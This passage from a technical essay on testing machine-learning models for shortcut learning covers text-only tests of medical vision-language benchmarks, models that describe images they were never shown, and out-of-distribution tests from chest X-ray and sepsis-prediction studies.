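4. **Edit.** A second language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third language model checks that the right answer is the same. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the model's probability for its usual label falls significantly.

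The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing the words that the premise and hypothesis shared had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "entailment" by about 15 points. Three patterns that misled BERT had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data.

The pattern most strongly linked to its label, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for ordinary negation words, which passed. The pattern appears in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test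 may have had too few examples.

To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on reviews, where words such as "stupid" or "superb" correlate strongly with the label. It confirmed none of the 13 patterns common enough to test. This makes sense, because the edit has to keep the review's opinion and can only reword it. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, which was mostly a check on the language models' judgment, the right answer was unchanged in 94.

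UNMASK can find only cues that someone could write as a rule, so it misses subtler ones such as topic or style. It often removes several patterns from a text at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. It also can't distinguish legitimate cues from shortcuts. On a dataset of online comments, it confirmed mentions of race and religion as shortcuts for "toxic", but it also confirmed insults such as "idiot", which are fair evidence of toxicity.

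### Medical questions without the images

Partial-input tests have become important again for language models that also read images, because the text of a question may be enough to answer it. In September 2025, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a series of such tests on medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short description of a patient with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without the images on 743 NEJM questions, 1,141 JAMA questions, and 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image.

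| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 image-dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89 → 67.56 | 86.59 → 82.91 | 66.28 → 37.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95 → 65.01 | 84.84 → 74.93 | 67.42 → 37.14 |
| o3 | 80.89 → 67.03 | 84.75 → 82.65 | 61.71 → 37.71 |
| o4-mini | 75.91 → 66.49 | 80.46 → 78.44 | 58.86 → 33.71 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90 → 37.28 | 69.94 → 68.89 | 46.29 → 3.43 |

Text can carry legitimate evidence. A patient's age, symptoms and history narrow down the diagnosis, and a doctor would use them too. This largely explains the JAMA results, since three clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text. A model that does well on these questions without images is using the case description properly, but the benchmark is a poor test of image reading.

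This objection applies less to the 175 selected questions, because Gu and colleagues chose ones whose text contained no clues, such as a bare "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among five options would get 20% right, or 35 questions. GPT-5 got 66 right (38%) without the images, and the margin of error of about 7 percentage points cannot explain the difference. However, the answer options can still help, since someone who knows that one of the five diseases is far more common than the others can beat 20% without reasoning badly.

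The result shows that GPT-5's score of 66% overstates how well it reads medical images, but not that it ignores the images it is given. It got another 50 questions right with the images, so it must have used many of them. Srikanth and Rudinger drew the same distinction for language inference.

GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, because it often refused to choose an answer when the image was missing. Refusing is a sensible response to such a question, but an accuracy score counts it as an error. A partial-input test should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

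### Shuffled options, replaced options and swapped images

Gu and colleagues then shuffled the answer options in the same 175 questions, which should make no difference. Without images, GPT-5 fell from 37.71% to 32.00% and o3 from 37.71% to 31.42%, while o4-mini stayed at 33.71%. The researchers take the falls as a sign that models rely on the position of the options. But with images, shuffling raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.28% to 70.85%, a change of similar size that they attribute partly to chance. The falls could be due to chance as well. A better test than comparing two averages would be to count how many individual answers changed after shuffling, and compare that with how many change when the model sees the same question twice.

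Replacing one to four of the wrong options with options from other questions gave a clearer result. As the researchers replaced more, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily from 37.71% to 20.00%, which is exactly chance. With images, it rose from 66.28% to 90.86%, because options unrelated to the picture are easy to rule out. GPT-5 must therefore have been using information in the original set of wrong options when it had no image. It may have recognised a published question from them, or learned how question writers choose wrong answers to resemble the right one. Neither explanation involves medical knowledge, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

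In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without images rose to 42.86%, which they saw as a failure to admit uncertainty. Part of the rise occurs because a model that never picks "Unknown" has four options left instead of five, so its chance of guessing correctly goes from 20% to 25%.

In the last of these tests, a counterfactual one, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini, but rose from 36.7% to 41.7% for GPT-4o. Gu and colleagues attribute the falls to learned links between particular images and answers, but concede that the new images may be harder to read.

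The scores rule out the possibility that GPT-5 ignored the images entirely. If it had, it would have given the same answers as before. Since 83% of those were right for the old images, at most 17% could have been right for the new ones, but it scored 52%. Knowing which wrong options it chose would help explain the remaining errors. Errors from relying on a memorised answer would repeat the original answer, while errors from difficult images would be spread across the wrong options. The study does not report this breakdown or how well doctors did on the new versions.

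### Answers about images that do not exist

Gu and colleagues also read some of the models' explanations and found correct answers accompanied by descriptions of features nobody had shown the model. To measure how common this is, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any image or any hint that one was missing. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, most answers named a disease, often an urgent one such as a heart attack or melanoma.

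On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. This ratio makes the benchmarks look worse than they are because it includes lucky guesses. For example, one of the six consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy (50/70) by guessing at random.

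A stronger result comes from a small text-only model that the researchers trained on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base version came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Like a hypothesis-only baseline, this result shows that the questions contain cues to the answers, but it doesn't show that other models use them.

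A model's score without the image also depends on what the tester tells it. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower under this instruction than when it received the question with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asking a model to guess will therefore miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

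Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which filters an existing benchmark. The tester has each model answer every question without the image, removes every question that at least one model got right, and compares the models on the rest with the images included. In a comparison of three models, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of the benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

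These numbers partly result from the filter itself. On a perfect benchmark with five options per question and no clues in the text, each of three models would still guess a fifth of the answers correctly. If they guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would remove about half of the benchmark. Every model's text-based guess was wrong on the remaining questions, so a model that repeats its guesses scores zero. That can push accuracy below the 20% expected from guessing, as it did for GPT-5.1. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against reading the new scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the filtering. Asking each question several times and removing only those that a model answers correctly more often than chance would keep many good questions.

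### Why training allows a model to ignore the image

In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traced mirages to the way these models learn. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that ignores the image does worse on this measure than the best possible model that uses it by exactly

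H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If the wording gives no clue, ignoring the image costs one bit per question. If the wording alone makes "yes" 90% likely, it costs only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the questions in the training data, the less a model gains from learning to look.

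The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering without evidence. The proof assumes an ideal model with unlimited data, so it does not show that any particular model ignores images, but it explains why more data of the same kind may not help.

Ahmed and colleagues showed models each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. Ten open models answered as if the invalid image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. Training them to decline when the image was blank or wrong cut these mirage rates to between 3% and 18%, but the models also declined some valid questions. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such refusals rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average. The mirage rates are probably too high, because the language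 model that judged the answers was stricter than human reviewers.

Testing only with blank images can miss a model's failure to reject wrong ones. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to decline questions about blank images but not about wrong ones. It stopped answering questions about blank images but still answered 92% of questions that came with the wrong image. Another patient's X-ray is the hardest case and the most likely to occur in a hospital, where a misfiled scan looks normal.

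### Repeating the question and its close variants

A language model may give different answers to the same question even when the wording is unchanged. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation together with the effect of small changes. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or visual details, and sometimes the right answer.

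The researchers tested 18 models released in 2026 and asked each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family of four questions right, which required answering each question correctly four times. The five best averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 points on whole families.

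Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a family counts only if all 16 answers are correct. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get all 16 right in only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got wrong on only some tries.

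In an invariance test, a model's answer may change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit. Testers should first repeat the unedited question several times, and count the edit as the cause only if answers change more often after editing than between repeats.

The benchmark is a stress test, so its scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They removed 64 families because too few people could solve the original. They then removed 115 of the remaining 251 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or problems with the automatic grading, which shows how easily a small edit can go wrong. People were right on 91% of the originals that were left, but they answered each only once and never saw the variants, so there is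 no human score to compare with the 86%.

A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to misreading an image, so most of the errors were not shortcuts. It attributed another 8% to the tested model answering the familiar version of a question and missing the changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. An altered riddle is a conflict case in which the cue is the familiar wording.

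## Building controlled out-of-distribution tests

Editing single films shows whether M's answers depend on the scanner mark. To learn how many more patients M would misdiagnose at a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis, the developers need a test set in which it is also unrelated. A controlled out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way and are otherwise as similar as possible. Here the developers change q, the share of films in which the mark agrees with the diagnosis.

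The hospital's 1,000 held-out films are enough for a small test of this kind, because even the rarest combinations of mark and diagnosis have 50 films each. Drawing 50 films from each of the four combinations gives the developers 200 films in which half the patients still have pneumonia but the mark matches the diagnosis only half the time. Drawing more films where the mark and diagnosis conflict than films where they agree reverses the correlation.

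| Share of agreeing cases (q) | Model F | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 42% |

All the films come from the same hospital, so little besides the mark can explain M's drop in accuracy. The rebalanced scores can be calculated from M's accuracy of 96% on agreeing cases and 36% on conflict cases, so rebalancing adds no evidence to a breakdown by slice. It turns the slice scores into a forecast for places where q is different, but the forecast is no more precise than those scores. M's accuracy on conflict cases was measured on 100 films, so the 42% could be anything from about 34% to 50%.

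### Why a drop on merely different data is hard to interpret

Suppose the developers now try M at a second hospital, where q is 0.5 and the films are harder to read, which lowers every model's score by five points. M scores 61%, a drop of 29 points. A model with no shortcut could fall just as far if the films were hard enough to read, so the developers can't tell what is wrong from the drop alone.

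Real hospitals usually differ in more than two ways. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared X-rays from three hospital systems and acknowledged that the criteria for labeling pneumonia differed slightly. One system counted an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two. The researchers also point out that a model can score higher on external data, for instance when the training hospital's labels are noisy and a doctor has picked clear examples for the external test. A model whose score doesn't drop may therefore still rely on a shortcut.

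One way to divide M's 29-point drop is to run a reference model, F, on the same films. F ignores the mark and falls from 90% to 85%. This five-point drop estimates the extra difficulty, and the other 24 points of M's drop come from the cue.

Another way is to compare matched cases. At the second hospital, M is right on 91% of agreeing cases and 31% of conflict cases. If the developers weight those cases nine to one, as at the first hospital, M scores

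0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 31 = 85%.

M's accuracy drops five points with the mix held constant. Changing the mix to half and half lowers accuracy from 85% to 61%, which accounts for the other 24 points.

The two methods agree here only because the harder films lower both models' accuracy by the same amount. Suppose instead that the films are harder because the lungs are blurred, and that predictions based on the lungs are right 85% of the time instead of 90%. M uses the lungs in only 40% of cases, so the blur lowers its accuracy by two points and it scores 64%. Matching still correctly attributes two points of M's drop to difficulty and 24 to the cue, but subtracting F's five-point drop would attribute five to difficulty and 21 to the cue. However, matching requires someone to have recorded the mark at both hospitals. Using a reference model doesn't, but the team needs a reason to believe that the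 reference model ignores the cue.

A team without a model like F can train one on films from the second hospital and test it on other films from there. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real distribution shifts, also uses reference models trained on data from the target setting. If the local model scores 85%, M's extra 24 points of error can't be due to unreadable films. But the local model may have learned a shortcut of its own, which would make the films look easier than they are.

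The team can also keep the test data fixed and change the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, did this with probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate how reliable its answer is. They tested each probe on the same questions after training it on the same number of examples from other datasets, some of them for a quite different task. Because the test questions stay the same, harder questions cannot explain a drop in performance.

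### Splitting a drop when many features change

Matching on one cue takes simple arithmetic, but matching requires a more complex method when the input has dozens of features and nobody has singled one out. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) describe a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland.

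The nine points could have three sources. Maryland may have more people of a kind for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the training data may help. People with the same characteristics may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia, which calls for new data or additional features. Or Maryland may have people of a kind that was rare in the training data, and a survey could target them.

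To separate these, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to guess which state a record comes from. Records that it cannot place confidently are common to both states. Giving those records more weight produces a shared population S, in which a type of person with frequency p in one state and frequency q′ in the other has a weight proportional to pq′/(p + q′). The drop is then the sum of three differences:

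(West Virginia accuracy − accuracy on S with West Virginia's outcomes)
+ (accuracy on S with West Virginia's outcomes − accuracy on S with Maryland's outcomes)
+ (accuracy on S with Maryland's outcomes − Maryland accuracy).

The middle difference compares like with like, and the other two come from the changed mix of people.

The method also accepts a summary of the input and label in place of the full input, so it can be applied to M using two types of case, agreeing and conflict. The shared population is then 79% agreeing cases. M's accuracy falls from 90% to 83.6% on that population at the first hospital, then to 78.6% on the same population at the second, and then to 61% on the second hospital's own mix. These are losses of 6.4, 5 and 17.6 points. The 5-point loss is due to difficulty, and the other two add up to the 24 points due to the cue.

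This clean separation depends on choosing the right summary. If the team used general image features instead, the cue's effect could appear in any of the three terms. When the lungs make the diagnosis clear, a conflict case is just a rarer kind of film. But when the lungs are ambiguous, the mark helps predict pneumonia at the first hospital and not at the second, so its effect would count as a changed relationship between film and diagnosis. The split narrows the search for a cause, but someone still has to identify the cue.

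Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to divide a performance drop among several simultaneous changes. Each change's Shapley value is its effect averaged over every order in which the changes could have happened. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with a large drop, which a small average drop can hide.

### What each design isolates and what it costs

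| Design | What it isolates | What can still mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance or reverse a cue | Reliance on one named cue | Conflict cases may be harder for other reasons | Recording the cue and finding conflict cases |
| Leave out one site | Reliance on anything peculiar to the training sites | Patients, labels and equipment change together | One training run per site |
| Test on later data | The effect of time at one place | The cue may not have changed yet | Waiting for outcomes |
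| Graded corruption | Sensitivity to one kind of damage, such as blur | Artificial damage may not resemble real damage | Little |
| Synthetic or simulated scenes | Any factor the software can vary alone | The scenes may look unlike real ones | Building and checking the software |
| External validation | Performance at a real new place | Almost everything changes at once | Access to data and new labels |

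A developer with data from several hospitals would naturally leave one out for testing. One WILDS dataset contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and models are tested on finding tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Such a test would expose M if the mark meant something different at the hospital left out. M would pass, however, if every hospital kept a separate machine for its pneumonia ward and those machines all left the same mark.

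Later data often differ from earlier data in several ways at once, and sometimes the two overlap in time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 X-ray model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The first set runs to February 2021 and the second to January 2022, but they overlap by almost 11 months, so the passage of time is only one possible explanation for the difference. The researchers also re-split the original training set 200 times, which helps show how much a score depends on chance in the split.

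Graded corruption tests add noise or blur in steps and record how quickly accuracy falls. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that training on artificially blurred images improves performance on real blurry ones, so these tests can be informative about blur, but they can be badly misleading about shortcuts. Suppose a level of blur hides pneumonia but leaves the mark readable. F would drop to chance, 50%, while M would still get 74%, as it does when the lungs are covered. A team comparing the two curves would conclude that M is more robust.

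Simulation offers the tightest control. In a driving simulator, a team can replay one street crossing with the same pedestrian and traffic, removing only the painted stripes, without putting anyone at risk. If the car's software has learned to use the stripes as a cue for pedestrians, it will brake late when they are gone. On real roads, crossings without stripes also tend to have different traffic and lighting, which makes the effect of the stripes harder to isolate. The simulator also provides the correct answer automatically, since the program put the pedestrian there.

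A model may fail on a simulated street because the rain or skin looks unrealistic, so the team should first recreate some ordinary real scenes in the simulator and check that the scores match. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial shifts need not carry over to real ones. It is also hard to guess which real shifts matter. When they tested object recognition on real driving footage from different locations, they found no appreciable drop in performance.

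External validation has the opposite strengths, but reporting only accuracy can waste them. Suppose a third hospital's scanners leave no mark and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. M uses a missing mark as evidence of health, so the healthy patients are agreeing cases and the sick ones are conflict cases. M's accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%, the same as on its original test data, but it detects only 36% of the pneumonia cases.

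### Pneumonia detection across three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested whether models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays work on data from other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A model trained on data from both had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

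Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the films, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the held-out test. That rate can't help rank patients within a single hospital, and the network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, no worse than at either hospital. The drop from 0.931 on the held-out test therefore seems due less to a failure to read Indiana's films than to the loss of a hospital cue that had inflated the held-out score.

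Researchers built five training sets that differed only in how strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. Each set had 10,000 patients from every hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | Held-out AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
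| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana films were the same for all five networks, so their difficulty cannot explain the pattern. Held-out performance rose as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, but performance on the Indiana films did not improve. In the most extreme set, knowing the hospital would by itself give an AUC of about 0.76, more than the balanced network achieved by reading films. The evidence that performance in Indiana declined is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the balanced and most extreme networks (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

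Networks could identify the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. Metal tokens that technicians place on the patient helped, but cropping them out would not have been enough, because most regions of a typical NIH film indicated its origin. The problem can also arise within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only after inspecting the images by hand.

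The problem persists in larger models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined general-purpose networks for tissue slides that other developers build on. All of them strongly represented which medical centre a slide came from, and biological features outweighed the centre's signature in only one, by a small margin. A network can represent the centre without using it, but mistakes about cancer type were traceable to slides of other cancers from the same centre, which suggests that the networks did use it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes another comparison of 20 such networks, none of which was fully robust. Correcting for differences in staining and between batches of slides did not remove the drops in performance between centres.

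### COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such systems to test them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version 2021). In the usual training data, every positive film came from one source and every negative film from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In their version, 408 positive films came from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and the negative films from an NIH archive.

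On films from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Before attributing the loss to shortcuts, the researchers checked other explanations. Simpler networks did no better, so excess complexity did not explain the loss. The Spanish data also defined "positive" differently, using laboratory tests, whereas films chosen for publication probably show visible disease. When the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, the performance gap remained. Swapping the left and right markers between films also changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches did.

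Training on the Spanish films and testing on the others produced a similar drop, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region. Some cues worked in both datasets. Patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative films, and networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Part of the performance that remained in the external test may therefore have come from shortcuts. Because the networks had already lost half their performance in that test, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease, though they did not measure the exact share.

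Probably few patients were affected. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that at least one of the published models had reached several hospitals, possibly just for research, and that DeGrave judged clinical use to be rare or nonexistent. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) later showed that subtler cues, such as contrast and sharpness, can also serve as shortcuts. These depend on the equipment, so erasing text and markers does not remove them.

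Some developers arranged an external test before selling a product. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* reports an independent validation at five institutions of a model for analyzing CT scans. The model performed significantly worse in this test at outlining infected tissue and grading the suspicion of COVID-19, but not at outlining the lungs. Because lung outlining was unaffected, poor image quality alone is unlikely to explain the two declines.

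### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic Systems that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

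The two tests measured different things, so the gap between their results can't be attributed solely to the move to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two groups defined sepsis differently.

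The timing rule matters because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order predicts sepsis without providing an early warning. This cue would work at almost any hospital, so testing the model at a new one under Epic's definition could have confirmed the good score. The timing rule exposes the problem by discarding late alerts.

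*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

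Since the patients and definitions were the same, the improvement came from the new version. It is unclear how much of it is due to a better design, because each health system had first tuned the new model on its own past patients. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so the new model does more than react to those orders.

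The four sites also show that one site's result is weak evidence about another's. Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to raise one at 37. The model did worse at the two sites that were each a single specialist teaching hospital, where more of the sepsis began after admission. For the same Michigan patients, the AUC was 0.82 when each visit counted once and 0.72 when every prediction during the stay counted separately. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

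### Dividing external patients by similarity

When a model performs poorly on external patients, the model may be flawed or the patients may just be different. To tell which, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose measuring how closely each external patient resembles the development data.

One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. If the autoencoder is trained only on patients from the hospitals whose data was used to develop the model, it reconstructs similar records well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is compared with those patients. A hospital can share the autoencoder with outside testers without sharing its patients' records.

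The next step depends on where the model will be used. If it will stay at the development hospitals, the testers reweight the external patients to match the development population, compare the result with the held-out score, and check how quickly performance declines as patients differ more from that population. If the model will move to the external hospital, the testers evaluate it on all of that hospital's patients. They score patients who resemble the development population separately from those who don't, to see which patients would get unreliable predictions.

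Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve replacement through a catheter. They used data on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals, training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth, with each hospital serving once as the test site. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For four of the five hospitals, the external score was worse than the held-out score. Reweighting shrank or removed the gap for three of them, but the gap remained for the other. At one of the three, the error rose sharply only among the least familiar tenth of patients. They conclude that the model in that case is suitable for the hospitals that developed it, provided that a filter withholds predictions for very unfamiliar patients.

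The Brier score can make unfamiliar patients look harder to predict than they are. A model that gives everyone in a group the group's true death rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.029 at a rate of 3% and 0.056 at 6%. If unfamiliar patients are sicker, their score will be higher, and therefore worse, even when the model is equally good at identifying who is at risk. The researchers chose the measure because subgroup scores average to the overall score, and they also report AUC. They acknowledge that there is no natural dividing line between familiar and unfamiliar patients, and that reweighting is not very informative when few external patients resemble the original ones.

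The method works for some shortcuts but can falsely reassure testers about others. If the second hospital's scanners leave the same mark as the first's, its films look familiar individually, and M's low score on them correctly points to a flaw in M. If the second hospital's scanners leave no mark, the films may count as unfamiliar, and the testers would attribute M's drop to a difference between populations. The populations do differ, but the difference matters only because M relies on the mark. If the testers concluded that M was safe to use at the first hospital, they would be right only until that hospital bought new scanners.

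### Whether one shift predicts another

A controlled test shows how a model handles one shift, and the result may not carry over to the next hospital, which may differ in some other way. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand artificial image damage but not a change of dataset, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard set of photographs but consistently harmed it on satellite images. In Zech and colleagues' study, a network trained only on NIH X-rays did about as well in Indiana (an AUC of 0.725, against 0.750 at NIH) but significantly worse at Mount Sinai (0.695), a drop that a team with outside data only from Indiana would have missed.

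Changing the type of distribution shift can even reverse the ranking of methods. Stacey and colleagues rated their probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After training on a range of datasets that excluded the test dataset, one method scored 0.59 and a simpler probe scored 0.46. After training on a single other dataset for the same task, the first method scored −0.14 and the simpler probe scored 0.26. Of the papers they surveyed, 54% had tested only one type of shift.

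The objection applies most strongly to treating one external score as proof that a model is robust in general, and less to testing a named cue. M's 60-point gap between agreeing and conflict cases shows how M uses the mark, and the team can use it to forecast M's accuracy wherever the mark's link to pneumonia changes. The team can't use it to forecast accuracy on portable scanners or children's films, which need their own tests. The team can choose which tests to build from the list of what will vary in use, drawn up before anyone looked at scores. For differences that nobody listed, the best available guide is the spread of scores across several sites, and sites that share a supplier and a way of working should not count as independent.

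### Running the test before release

For the X-ray classifier, an independent validator would choose the films, have someone record each film's mark and diagnosis, and write down what differs from the training data and what stays the same. The test would have two versions built from different films: a working version that developers can run as often as they like, and a sealed version that the validator keeps and runs once, on the final candidate, before any shadow run on live patients.

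The sealed films must stay out of training because a network can learn to treat them as a special case. If the developers add conflict cases from the second hospital to the training data, the model may learn to ignore the mark on films that look like that hospital's and still rely on it everywhere else. This is a realistic risk because networks can identify a film's hospital almost perfectly. Other conflict cases can go into training, preferably from several hospitals.

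Tuning on the test films inflates the scores. If a team scores 20 models on 100 conflict cases, where the shortcut points to the wrong answer, and each model has a true accuracy of 90% and makes errors independently, the best will score about 95% by luck. Koh and colleagues give developers guidelines on avoiding overfitting to the test distribution, and ask them to report scores both inside and outside the training distribution.

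The team needs a new sealed set after changing the model in response to results on the old set. It also needs one when the hospital changes its equipment or how it labels films, or when the supplier enters a market unlike its previous ones. The old set is still useful for comparing versions on the same cases, as in the study of Epic's two models.

The team should set the pass mark before seeing any results, based on the loss of accuracy the hospital could tolerate. Suppose the hospital would accept losing five points of accuracy if the share of agreeing cases fell from 0.9 to 0.1. Accuracy changes by 0.8 times the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflict cases, so the largest acceptable gap is 5/0.8 = 6.25 points. With 500 films of each kind, a model that is right about 90% of the time has a margin of error of 3.7 points on the gap. To be confident that the true gap is acceptable, the team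 should pass only models with a measured gap below about 2.5 points. A model like F, with no true gap, would still fail about one time in eleven.

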